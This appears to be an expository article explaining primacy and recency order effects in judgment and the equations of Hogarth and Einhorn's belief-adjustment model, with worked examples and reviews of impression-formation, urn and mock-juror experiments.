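# Order Effects in Sequential Evidence Integration and the Belief-Adjustment Model

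## What order effects are and how they are measured

An order effect is a difference in a final judgment caused only by the order in which a person receives the evidence. For example, two jurors might hear the same testimony but form different opinions of the defendant because one heard the alibi first and the other heard it last. The effect is called primacy when early evidence influences the final judgment more than equally strong late evidence, and recency when the late evidence has more influence. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, calls order effects ubiquitous and often large, citing examples from persuasion, legal decisions, auditing and the evaluation of political candidates.

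Much of the research tries to predict the direction of an order effect. The best-known attempt is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It bases its prediction on how the researcher asks for the judgment, how long the series of evidence is and how complex the items are. The direction matters in practice for anyone who has to go through a long record before judging it, such as an auditor with a client's file or a person who watches a recording of an AI agent's work and labels it a success or a failure.

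### The order-reversal design

In the basic experiment, two groups of people get the same items in opposite orders, and the researcher compares their final judgments. The result is primacy if the group that got the favorable items first ends up more favorable than the other group, and recency if it ends up less favorable.

In the classic example, the social psychologist Solomon Asch (1946, *Forming Impressions of Personality*) read 34 people a list of traits belonging to an unnamed person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Most people in the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most in the second described a problem case whose difficulties got in the way of real abilities. The order also affected how people interpreted "impulsive" and "critical", which tended to count in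 the person's favor in the first group and against the person in the second.

Some people did not show the effect. Asch had another 24 people hear the unfavorable order, write a sketch, and then do the same for the favorable order. Of these, 14 said their impression had changed and 10 said it had not. Some of those 10 said they had waited for the end of the list before making up their minds. The effect was weaker with a different list of mostly good qualities that began or ended with "evasive." When "evasive" came last, some listeners gave it little weight, while others reversed the impression they had formed from the earlier words.

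Asch proposed that the first words set a direction and the listener then fits later words to it. To test this, he read 52 people the first three traits as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then told them that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two of the 52 had difficulty forming a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words as one list.

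A later study, Sullivan's *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (2019), also found Asch's primacy effect, but it was small. Sullivan used descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" and the same words in reverse order. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a catalog entry on replications of Asch, lists Sullivan's result as mixed. The entry also includes a failed replication by Nauts and colleagues, but they tested whether the trait "warm" dominates an impression, not the effect of order.

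Word lists may also be a poor guide to how people form impressions of each other in everyday life. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reported preregistered analyses of judgments of people's actual behavior across several situations. Judgments from the later situations tracked the overall impression more closely than judgments from the earlier ones. I would not count this as recency in the strict sense, because the study did not reverse the order of the situations, and perceivers knew the person better by the later ones.

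### Recall, and the order of different objects

Asch warned that this primacy was not primacy "in the sense of Ebbinghaus", a pioneer of memory research. Memory researchers use "primacy" and "recency" to mean that people more easily remember items from the beginning or the end of a list, which is the *Serial position effect*. An order effect in judgment concerns how much an item influenced the judgment, whether or not the person can still recall it. Recall and judgment can show different patterns within a single experiment. In *The independence of evaluative and item information*, Dreben, Fiske and Hastie had 80 undergraduates read four items about each of several people. Recall was better for the first and last items in every condition, while the impressions showed recency in some conditions and slight primacy in others.

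Order effects, in the sense used here, also differ from effects of the order in which a judge meets different objects. In figure skating, whether a fall lowers a skater's score more at the start of a routine or at the end is a question about order effects, because the same evidence about one skater could be arranged in either order. Whether it helps to skate first or last in the competition is a separate question, since each skater gives a different performance. Findings such as the preference for political candidates or foods that come first in a series, which the Bonn Institute cites in a discussion of first impressions, belong to that separate question. So does *Do People Avoid Extreme Judgments in the Beginning?* (2023), which considers calibration and contrast as explanations. Calibration here means, roughly, that judges hold back extreme scores until they know the range, which could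 change the first skater's score even if the judge weighed every moment of the routine equally.

### What Bayes' rule requires

To say that an order effect is a mistake, one needs a standard for what the judgment should have been. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. It is easiest to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a hypothesis and that of its rival. For two items x and y, and rival hypotheses H and L:

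log-odds after both items = starting log-odds + ln[P(x|H) / P(x|L)] + ln[P(y|H) / P(y|L)]

Each item contributes a fixed amount, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

Suppose a manager wants to know whether a new worker has high or low ability and starts at even odds. Success on a hard task (x) is four times as likely from a high-ability worker, so it adds ln 4, or about +1.39, to the log odds of high ability. A missed deadline (y) is twice as likely from a low-ability worker, so it adds ln ½, or about −0.69.

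| Order | Start | After one item | After both items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, then missed deadline | 0 (50%) | +1.39 (80%) | +0.69 (67%) |
| Missed deadline, then success | 0 (50%) | −0.69 (33%) | +0.69 (67%) |

The manager's beliefs in the two rows differ along the way, as they should, and agree at the end. The missed deadline lowers the probability by 13 percentage points in the first row and 17 in the second, even though this manager makes no error. Detecting an order effect therefore requires comparing the final judgments, since unequal steps in percentage points can occur without one.

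*The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) illustrates the principle with a similar pair of workers and states it for conditionally independent signals and a fixed state. Conditional independence means that once the manager knows the worker's true ability, one result carries no further information about the other. If the items overlap, say because two references come from colleagues who compared notes, whichever reference arrives second should change the manager's estimate less. The total change is still the same in both orders, provided that the order itself carries no information. The assumption of a fixed state matters more, because if the worker's ability may be changing, recent results deserve extra weight and recency can be correct.

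An order effect is therefore an error only against a stated benchmark. In an urn experiment, participants see balls from one of two urns with known mixtures and estimate which urn it is. The researcher sets the probabilities, so there is a correct answer. Asch's lists have no correct answer, because nobody can say how favorable an impression those six words warrant. A listener might also reasonably suppose that a speaker mentions the most important trait first. Sullivan tested this and found no evidence that it explains the effect. Still, a difference between two groups' impressions shows only that order mattered, not which group, if either, was right.

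When a problem has a correct answer, many people give the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. Sarnoff showed participants four signals, three pointing one way and one pointing the other, and varied the position of the conflicting signal. Only about a quarter to a third of participants gave answers that depended on the order. When the conflicting signal came last, these participants' belief in the better-supported state was between 25 and 57 percentage points lower than when it came earlier, often low enough to favor the wrong state. When it came earlier, its exact position made almost no difference. A modest order effect in a group average can therefore come from a minority who show a very large effect, while most participants show none.

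### Two ways of asking for the judgment

Researchers collect judgments in two ways. In step-by-step responding, the judge reports a judgment after every item. In end-of-sequence responding, the judge reports one judgment after the last item. These terms describe only when the researcher asks for a judgment. A judge who answers only at the end may still revise an opinion silently throughout the sequence, or may wait until the end to form one, as some of Asch's listeners said they did.

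Order effects can depend on whether people give a single judgment at the end or also give judgments along the way. Mink and Briggs (1965), in *Content and Order in the Formation of Impressions*, gave readers two contrasting descriptions of a character from each of three short stories. Some descriptions dominated the final rating regardless of order. Otherwise, readers who gave a single rating at the end showed primacy, and those who also gave a rating halfway showed recency. Schlottmann asked 80 children, aged about six and nine, to judge from a series of cards how nice a story child had been all year, or how much treasure a city held. The children showed strong recency when they answered after every card and none when they answered only at the end.

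### The temporal weighting curve

An order reversal yields one number, the gap between two groups. To see where in the series the influence lies, researchers need a weight for each position. Schlottmann uses a model from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who from the 1960s studied how people combine pieces of information that arrive one after another:

judgment = w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₀ is the opinion before any evidence, each later s is the value of an item (positive if favorable, negative if unfavorable), and each w is the weight of a position. The temporal weighting curve plots the items' weights by position. A flat curve means no order effect, a falling curve means primacy, and a rising curve means recency.

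The formula also shows why the reversal design works when the good and bad items differ in strength. If the favorable item has value a and the unfavorable one −b, the judgment after "good, then bad" minus the judgment after "bad, then good" is (w₁ − w₂)(a + b), so its sign depends only on the weights. This is useful because strengths do differ. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 undergraduates went through all 20 orderings of three favorable and three unfavorable adjectives and said after each word whether they liked the person. The results showed recency, and the unfavorable words tended to influence judgments more than the favorable ones.

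With longer series the reversal design can miss a good deal. Take four positions with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Two good items followed by two bad ones give exactly the same judgment as the reverse, and a researcher would report no order effect, although the ends of the series count four times as much as the middle. This worry is not hypothetical. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviews decades of urn-type experiments and finds some in which early signals outweigh the middle ones and others in which the latest signals do. But he knows of no experiment that set out to identify both, and the typical design can show only which of them dominates. (Benjamin uses "primacy" and "recency" for comparisons with the middle of the series, so on his usage one curve can show both.)

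A factorial design avoids this problem. Four positions and two kinds of item give 16 possible series, which Schlottmann divided between two groups of children. The weight of the third position, for example, is then calculated from the difference between the average judgment for all series with a favorable card there and the average for all series with an unfavorable one. The design also tests the weighted-sum model, because if the model is right, the effect of a card in one position should not depend on which cards fill the others. Schlottmann reports that the model fits adult data in many domains, from colored balls to connected paragraphs.

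That fit counts somewhat against Asch's view that early words change the meaning of later ones, because Anderson's model keeps each item's value fixed and lets only its weight vary. But it does not quite refute Asch, because if a good first word raised the value of every later word by a constant amount, the data would still look like a weighted sum with a heavier weight on the first position.

Urn experiments allow a rough estimate of the curve in log-odds, where Bayes' rule gives every signal a weight of 1. Averaging published estimates from step-by-step experiments, Benjamin finds that people give a new signal about 0.53 of its proper weight and carry over about 0.88 of their existing log-odds. Each new signal therefore slightly reduces the weight of all earlier ones, and for a series of four these figures imply weights of about 0.36, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.53. This is a mild recency effect,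 with every signal well underweighted. If people carried over all of their existing log-odds, every signal would have a weight of 0.53, so they would still update far too little but show no order effects. I would treat this calculation only as a first approximation, because it assumes that people carry forward nothing except their current belief. Sarnoff found that they do carry forward more, since participants reached more extreme beliefs after watching a series of signals than after starting from an equivalent probability given by the experimenter.

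### Adding and averaging

Someone who combines evidence by adding changes their judgment by the value of each new item, so a mildly favorable fact raises the judgment however high it already is.

A judge who averages moves the judgment toward the value of each new item, so a mildly favorable fact lowers a very favorable impression.

Bayes' rule combines independent evidence by adding log-odds. Two independent items that each favor a hypothesis by 4 to 1 should together favor it by 16 to 1, but averaging them gives only 4 to 1. People often average anyway. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* counts this among the best-supported findings about human judgment, and also describes a strong recency effect in inference tasks.

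Anderson's averaging account has a step-by-step form, in which Rₙ is the judgment after item n:

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + wₙ(sₙ − Rₙ₋₁)

The judge moves the current opinion a fraction wₙ of the way toward each new item. One more kind act therefore hardly changes the judge's opinion of somebody already known to be kind, while a single cruel act changes it a lot. Averaging does not by itself produce an order effect. If the fraction shrinks in the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, the final opinion is the plain mean of the items, and their order has no effect. If the fraction stays constant, each new item dilutes all the earlier ones, so later items count more, which is a recency effect.

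## The equations of the belief-adjustment model

Anderson's step-by-step formula is a special case of the rule that Hogarth and Einhorn proposed in 1992. Their judge holds a belief between 0 (the hypothesis is certainly false) and 1 (it is certainly true) and revises it after each item:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ is the anchor, meaning the belief just before item k arrives, and Sₖ is the belief just after. The judge gives the item a value, s(xₖ), and compares it with a reference point, R. The weight wₖ determines how much of the difference goes into the new belief. (In Anderson's formula R stood for the judgment. From here on it stands for the reference point.)

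### The reference point

In evaluation mode, the judge codes each item as for or against the hypothesis. Item values run from −1 to +1 and R is 0, so every favorable item raises the belief and every unfavorable one lowers it. In estimation mode, item values run from 0 to 1, like the belief itself, and R is the current belief:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − Sₖ₋₁]

This is Anderson's formula in different notation. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, call the two versions the adding model and the averaging model.

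In estimation mode, an item's value is how likely the hypothesis would be given that item alone, so a mildly favorable item can lower a strong belief. A pigment test with no bearing on whether a painting is authentic has a value of 0.5 and moves a confident curator's belief toward 0.5. In evaluation mode, the same test has a value of 0 and leaves the curator's belief unchanged.

Uninformative evidence does sometimes move people's judgments toward neutral, as in experiments by Shanteau and Troutman that the psychologist Lola Lopes cites in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* (1981). To explain why people average, Lopes proposes that they take the items one at a time, compare each with their current judgment, and move the judgment to somewhere between the two. Any point between two values is a weighted average of them, so the result looks like averaging, though nobody has to compute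 an average.

Lopes tested this with a task about milling machines. In the second of two experiments, 39 students had to decide whether a machine was producing 75% oversized parts or 75% undersized ones. They saw a sample of ten parts, rated their belief, saw another ten from the same machine and revised the rating. In some trials both samples favored the same hypothesis, so under Bayes' rule the second should always have increased the student's confidence. The revisions went in the right direction 92% of the time when the second sample was the stronger one, but only 25% of the time when it was the weaker.

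The size of the adjustments also matters, because a judge who moves halfway toward the second item ends at the mean of the two in either order. Lopes's students moved further. Those who first saw one oversized part and nine undersized ones gave an average rating of 0.09 for the "oversized" hypothesis. They then saw eight oversized parts and two undersized ones, a sample rated 0.82 on its own, and raised their rating to 0.59, about two-thirds of the way from 0.09 to 0.82. In the opposite order, the final rating was 0.28. Bayes' rule gives 0.10 in both orders, since the two samples together contain nine oversized parts and eleven undersized ones. Lopes suggests that once people have turned a sample into a rating, they work from the rating and no longer compare the samples, so they don't notice which sample was stronger.

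Most of these students' revisions fit estimation mode, although they were choosing between two hypotheses and might have been expected to count each sample as for or against. The wording of a question therefore does not determine which mode people will use.

Another explanation for why favorable evidence can lower a belief is that the judge stays in evaluation mode but expects more than zero from each item. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with only circumstantial evidence, after which a juror may think the defendant less likely to be guilty. If the juror's reference point, R, is 0.3 and the witness is worth 0.2, the difference is −0.1, and the testimony counts against the prosecution. The paper compares this variant, where R is a free parameter between −1 and 1, with the simplest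 version, where R is 0. A single weakly favorable item can help distinguish the variant from averaging. If the judge starts out neutral, averaging should raise the belief a little after such an item, while a high reference point can lower it.

### The contrast effect

Hogarth and Einhorn make the weight of an adjustment depend on the anchor:

wₖ = αSₖ₋₁ when s(xₖ) − R is negative

wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) when s(xₖ) − R is positive

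The parameter α is a person's sensitivity to negative evidence, and β is their sensitivity to positive evidence. Both lie between 0 and 1. A juror with α = 0.9 and β = 0.2 gives up a belief in the defendant's guilt quickly and regains it slowly, while a juror with α = 0 ignores everything the defense presents. Busemeyer and colleagues use the version in which both parameters equal 1.

Under this rule, negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. The rule also keeps beliefs on the scale, because the room for upward adjustment shrinks to zero as the belief approaches 1. The idea goes back to a 1987 version of the model, which Entin, Serfaty and Forester (1989) tested in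 *Sequential processing of information from multiple sources*. They used a computer task loosely modeled on a missile warning officer's work and found that the order of the evidence had a critical effect.

Bayes' rule also produces unequal changes in percentage points, but in a different pattern. In evaluation mode with α = 1, an item that lowers a belief from 0.5 to 0.25 has a strength of 0.5 and halves any belief, so 0.9 becomes 0.45 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is false also lowers 0.5 to 0.25, but it lowers 0.9 only to 0.75. A Bayesian who is nearly certain changes little in response to any one ordinary piece of evidence, whereas in Hogarth and Einhorn's model, negative evidence lowers a belief most when the person is nearly certain.

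### Why mixed evidence gives recency

Suppose a judge starts at S₀ and responds step by step to one positive item of strength a and one negative item of strength b. In evaluation mode, the items have values +a and −b.

If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to S₀ + βa(1 − S₀). The negative item then removes a fraction αb of whatever the belief has become:

positive then negative: [S₀ + βa(1 − S₀)](1 − αb)

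If the negative item comes first, the belief drops to S₀(1 − αb). The positive item then closes a fraction βa of the remaining distance to 1:

negative then positive: S₀(1 − αb) + βa[1 − S₀(1 − αb)]

Both expressions contain S₀(1 − αb), which cancels when we subtract the first from the second. What remains is

βa[1 − S₀(1 − αb) − (1 − S₀)(1 − αb)] = βa[1 − (1 − αb)] = αβab

The judge who hears the positive item last therefore ends up higher by αβab, which is a recency effect. With S₀ = 0.5, α = β = 1 and a = b = 0.5, the numbers are:

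| Order | Start | After one item | After both items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive, then negative | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Negative, then positive | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The gap is 0.25. Although the two items are equally strong and the judge started neutral, the final belief favors the side whose evidence came last.

The formula for the gap does not include the starting belief, so a skeptic and a believer with the same sensitivities should show gaps of the same size. If α or β is zero, the gap is zero, so a complete partisan, who ignores one side's evidence, shows no order effect. Because the gap is proportional to the product of the two items' strengths, halving both strengths cuts it to a quarter, and weak evidence should therefore produce very small order effects when there are only two items.

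It may help to think of a positive item as moving the belief part of the way to 1 and a negative item as moving it part of the way to 0. In a mixed series, each item partly undoes what came before, and nothing comes after the last item to undo it. In a consistent series, all the items pull toward the same end. Each positive item multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed number:

1 − Sₙ = (1 − S₀)(1 − βa₁)(1 − βa₂) … (1 − βaₙ)

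In evaluation mode, consistent evidence produces no order effect as long as the sensitivities stay constant. Each positive item multiplies 1 − S by a fixed factor, and the product is the same in any order. For example, starting from 0.5 with β = 1, positive items of strength 0.5 and 0.2 lead to a final belief of 0.8 in either order, although the belief passes through 0.75 if the stronger item comes first and 0.6 if the weaker one does. In a consistent negative series, each item multiplies S instead, so the order still doesn't affect the final belief.

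The recency here comes entirely from the contrast effect. If wₖ were constant, evaluation mode would be simple addition, and mixed evidence would produce no order effect either, unless the belief reached one end of the scale.

Averaging needs no contrast effect to produce recency. With a constant weight w, two items in estimation mode give

S₂ = (1 − w)²S₀ + w(1 − w)s(x₁) + w·s(x₂)

The second item has weight w in the final belief, and the first has weight w(1 − w). If one item has a high value h and the other a low value l, the final belief is higher by w²(h − l) when the high item comes last. This holds even when both items are favorable, so a consistent series can show an order effect in estimation mode. For a starting belief of 0.5, item values of 0.75 and 0.25, and a constant weight of 0.5, the final belief is 0.56 when the high item comes last and 0.44 when it comes first. If the weights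 follow the contrast rule with α = β = 1, the final beliefs are 0.61 and 0.39.

According to Busemeyer and colleagues, Hogarth and Einhorn proved that the averaging model always gives recency, whereas the adding model does not. Under both formulas, recency should be stronger when the items are further apart in value, and *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports this pattern for inconsistent evidence.

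### One adjustment at the end

So far the judge has revised the belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn's second process has a single adjustment, from the initial anchor, for the whole series:

Sₙ = S₀ + w[s(x₁, …, xₙ) − R]

The term s(x₁, …, xₙ) is a single value for all the items. If the judge had an opinion before the series began and combines the items by taking their unweighted mean, order has no effect. That would fit the children in Schlottmann's study, who showed no order effect when they answered only at the end.

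Primacy arises when the judge has no opinion beforehand and uses the first item as the anchor. In estimation mode the formula becomes

Sₙ = s(x₁) + w[s(x₂, …, xₙ) − s(x₁)]

If the judge takes the plain mean of the later items, the first item has a weight of 1 − w in the final belief, and each later item has a weight of w/(n − 1). With six items and w = 0.5, the first has a weight of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1. If three items have a value of 0.8 and three have a value of 0.2, the final belief is 0.62 when the higher-valued items come first and 0.38 when the lower-valued items do.

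Even then, primacy occurs only if w is smaller than (n − 1)/n, the condition for the first item to outweigh each later one. This is easier to satisfy with six items, where the limit is 0.83, than with two, where it is 0.5. The contrast effect also works against primacy, because an extreme first item sets an extreme anchor, which opposing evidence shifts more. With one item worth 0.8 and another worth 0.2, and with α equal to β, w is 0.8α in either order. Primacy then requires α to be below 0.625, so a judge at full sensitivity (α = 1) would show recency.

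The judge must also use the full value of the first item as the anchor. If the judge instead starts at a neutral 0.5 and adjusts for the first item in the usual way, processing a two-item series is the same as step-by-step revision, and evaluation mode again produces a recency effect.

### Sensitivity that falls during a long series

The model can also produce primacy through a decline in α and β over the series, even when the judge revises the belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn allow this decline because, they reason, each new item is a smaller part of all the evidence the judge has processed.

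In the two-item example above, suppose both sensitivities are 1 for the first item and 0.5 for the second. Positive then negative now gives 0.5625, and negative then positive gives 0.4375, so the recency effect of 0.25 has become a primacy effect of 0.125. The order effect disappears when both sensitivities fall to two-thirds for the second item. With weaker items, a much smaller fall produces primacy because the recency effect is smaller. If a = b = 0.1, primacy appears as soon as the sensitivities for the second item drop below about 0.91.

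In longer series, the two tendencies oppose each other at every position. Their combined effect is easiest to calculate when all items are equally strong and α equals β. Each item then moves the belief some fraction of the way toward 1 or 0, and every later item shrinks that contribution by its own fraction. The table gives the resulting temporal weighting curves for six items of strength 0.2, with a sensitivity of 1 for the first item. Each entry is how much higher the final belief would be if the item in that position were positive instead of negative.

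| Sensitivity | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays constant | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Falls by 10% per item | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Falls by 25% per item | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Constant sensitivity gives strong recency, and a fast decline gives primacy. In the middle row, where sensitivity falls by 10% with each item, the direction depends on the length of the series. After six items there is mild recency. If the same judge continues to twenty items, the weight per item rises until the seventh item and then falls, and the result is primacy, with the first item getting about 40% more weight than the last.

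A judge can be right to become less sensitive to new evidence as a sequence goes on. The anchor in this model is a single number that doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity* (Moreno and Rosokha, 2016) studied people learning the mix of black and white marbles in an urn, and gave the initial belief a weight as well as a value. In such a task, a belief based on many draws should move less when the next marble appears. If the initial belief is worth two draws, the correct weights for the following draws are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. This is estimation mode, with weights that decline at exactly the rate needed to remove any order effect. Primacy would mean the judge's weights fell faster than this.

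### Free parameters and possible refutations

To apply the model, a researcher needs a starting belief, a value for each item, the sensitivities α and β, their rate of decline (if any) and a reference point, and must decide whether to model one adjustment or many. Some of these quantities are hard to separate. In evaluation mode, β and the item's strength a appear only as the product βa, so a strong item with an insensitive judge can't be distinguished from a weak item with a sensitive one. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a separate measure of how strong the judge thinks the item is.

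Step-by-step responses nevertheless allow a direct test of the recency formula, because βa and αb can be calculated from them. The first response gives βa = (S₁ − S₀)/(1 − S₀) for people who get the positive item first, and αb = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ for those who get the negative item first. The product of these two values predicts the final gap with no free parameters.

Busemeyer and colleagues report suitable data from an experiment by Trueblood and Busemeyer, in which 291 undergraduates judged the probability of guilt in fictitious criminal cases. The students gave one judgment before any evidence, one after hearing the first side and one after hearing the second. Applying the formula to the average judgments gives the following gaps:

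| Prosecution | Defense | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The predicted direction is right in all four rows, but the observed gap grows much less with the strength of the evidence than a product would. This counts against evaluation mode with constant sensitivities, though not decisively, because the formula applies to individuals, and group averages need not follow it exactly if people differ in their sensitivities.

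For the same experiment, the averaging version predicts that, at full sensitivity, a strong defense can lower the belief in guilt so far that the prosecution's reply raises it to a higher level than it would have reached after a weak defense. Busemeyer and colleagues fitted this version and got a final probability of guilt of 0.756 when a strong prosecution followed a strong defense, and 0.747 when it followed a weak one. The students' averages were in the opposite order, at 0.69 and 0.779.

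Primacy in a mixed series with step-by-step responding would also contradict evaluation mode with constant sensitivities, as would any order effect in a consistent series or a gap whose size depends on the starting belief. But a defender of the model can usually explain such a result afterwards. Primacy might mean that sensitivity was falling, and an order effect in a consistent series might mean that people were averaging.

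In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, for example, participants took risks by inflating balloons. According to the paper's discussion, they might have used either mode, and they might have revised step by step, adjusted once for a whole series of balloons, or switched between the two. With that much freedom, the model fits nearly any outcome. Hogarth and Einhorn restrict this freedom by tying the choice of process to things a researcher can observe in advance: when the judge has to respond, how long the series is, and how complex the items are.

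## Response mode, series length and complexity: predictions and tests

Hogarth and Einhorn predict different order effects for different kinds of task. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, give the predictions in a table, which simplifies to this:

| Series | Step-by-step responding | End-of-sequence responding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
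| Short, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |

A short series has between 2 and 12 items, and a long one has at least 17. Complexity depends on how much information each item contains and on how familiar the judge is with the task. A trait adjective is a simple item, and a page of testimony about brain damage is a complex one for most people. The predictions for short series assume mixed evidence, because in evaluation mode the model predicts no order effect for a consistent series.

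Hogarth and Einhorn assume that people try to match how they process evidence to how often they have to answer. Someone who has to answer after every item revises their belief after every item, and the contrast effect then produces recency. Someone who has to answer only once tries to make a single adjustment at the end, with the first item as the anchor, which tends to produce primacy. But a single adjustment requires keeping all the evidence in mind. If the items are complex, this becomes too demanding, so people revise item by item even though they only have to answer once, and their final answer shows recency.

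The prediction about long series is based on the falling sensitivity described earlier and, according to Pietsch and Messier, on fatigue, which makes people pay less attention to later items.

A "force toward primacy" is a weaker prediction than primacy, because the contrast effect still pushes toward recency and either one can be stronger. Recency in a single long series therefore does not refute the model. It would be more of a problem if recency stayed the same or grew as the series got longer.

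Hogarth and Einhorn designed the model partly to account for experiments that others had already published, so those experiments are not independent tests of it. They also ran five new experiments, mainly on combinations of features that had little data. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) report in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that Hogarth and Einhorn found recency under both response modes in complex tasks.

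### Short series of simple items

The best-supported prediction in the table is that people show recency when they respond step by step to a short series of simple items. Children in Schlottmann's study showed it with cards, and so did students who said after each adjective whether they liked the person described.

Practice does not seem to remove order effects in simple tasks. In three experiments in *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned to tell hostile planes from commercial ones. On each trial they saw the plane's route and ID one after the other, stated their belief, and then found out the answer. Order effects persisted and generally matched Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, participants received explicit training in understanding the task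 and assessing individual pieces of evidence, but still showed significant recency.

One study reports primacy where the model predicts recency, but its evidence is weak. El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim (2018), in *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market*, had 21 postgraduate students in Egypt trade shares in a fictitious company. Seven of them traded in a market that got two pieces of bad news and then, a round later, two pieces of good news. Another seven got the good news first. These were the average prices:

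| Order | Before any news | After the first two items | After all four items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad news first | 126.75 | 119.56 | 124.63 |
| Good news first | 119.53 | 134.85 | 126.50 |

El-Gazzar and colleagues infer strong primacy because the price fell overall in one market and rose in the other. But the two markets' prices were already about 7 apart before any news arrived, and they ended less than 2 apart. Most of the difference between the overall changes therefore comes from the starting prices. Each order was also tested in only one market, so a few unusual traders could have produced the whole result.

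The evidence for primacy under end-of-sequence responding is less consistent, and much of it predates the model. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average at the end, and both experiments showed strong primacy. This usefully complements Asch's trait lists because a correct average weights every number equally, so primacy here is clearly an error.

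The children in Schlottmann's study, however, showed no primacy when they answered only at the end. Overall, it seems safer to predict that answering only at the end will reduce recency than that it will produce primacy.

### Consistent evidence

The model's prediction that consistent evidence produces no order effect has had less support. The 1993 study of consistent and inconsistent evidence tested it directly, partly by giving the same people both kinds of series. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in value, and much less on whether they pointed in the same direction. A strong and a weak positive item could therefore produce recency too.

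This result contradicts the prediction for evaluation mode but fits estimation mode, where even a consistent series can show an order effect. The participants were doing an evaluation task, by the study's classification, so a task that seems to require adding can still lead people to average. Anyone predicting order effects should probably look at how much the items differ in strength, even if they all support the same conclusion.

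### Mock jurors

Most studies of mock jurors belong in the row for short, complex series because they present only a few pieces of evidence, each piece takes some effort to understand, and few participants have judged a criminal case before. For these studies, the model predicts recency whether jurors give one judgment at the end or a judgment after every piece.

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two response modes with 159 people recruited online. The case was loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British solicitor accused of killing her two baby sons. Four pieces of evidence favored the prosecution and four favored the defense. Some participants estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48% when the defense's did. Their verdicts also depended on the order.

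The other participants saw each side's evidence as a set of four and answered after each set. Neither their final estimates nor their verdicts differed reliably between the two orders.

This second group also gave an opinion halfway through, so it was not a pure case of end-of-sequence responding, but that does not explain why the prediction failed. These participants should have shown recency whether they processed the eight pieces one at a time or treated each set as one large item, since in the latter case they would still have been responding step by step, to two items.

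In a second experiment, 93 people answered after each piece of evidence from the first side but only once for the second side. The final estimates were 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defense did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on how people process the later evidence. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +15 percentage points, so a substantial recency effect is still possible.

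The first experiment also raises a question about what caused the recency. At every stage, participants estimated how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Among those who answered after each piece of evidence, each new belief was close to what Bayes' rule implies, given the person's own previous belief and estimates for the new evidence.

If those estimates had been the same in both orders, Bayes' rule would have given no order effect. People may therefore have judged the same evidence to be stronger when it came later. The belief-adjustment model does not allow for this in evaluation mode, where an item's value is fixed and only its weight changes. But departures from Bayes' rule, each too small to detect, could also have added up to an order effect over eight steps.

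*Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) tested whether it matters who speaks last in court, and found recency in people who answered only at the end. In US federal trials, the prosecution gets a final rebuttal after the defense's closing argument, while German law gives the defendant the last word.

They ran two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about an employee accused of stealing money from a company safe. Participants read each piece of evidence once and could not go back to it. The table gives the results of the second experiment for those who gave only a final judgment:

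| Order of the evidence | Voted guilty | Average estimated probability of guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incriminating first, exculpating last | 28% | 54% |
| Mixed throughout | 41% | 65% |
| Exculpating first, incriminating last | 55% | 69% |

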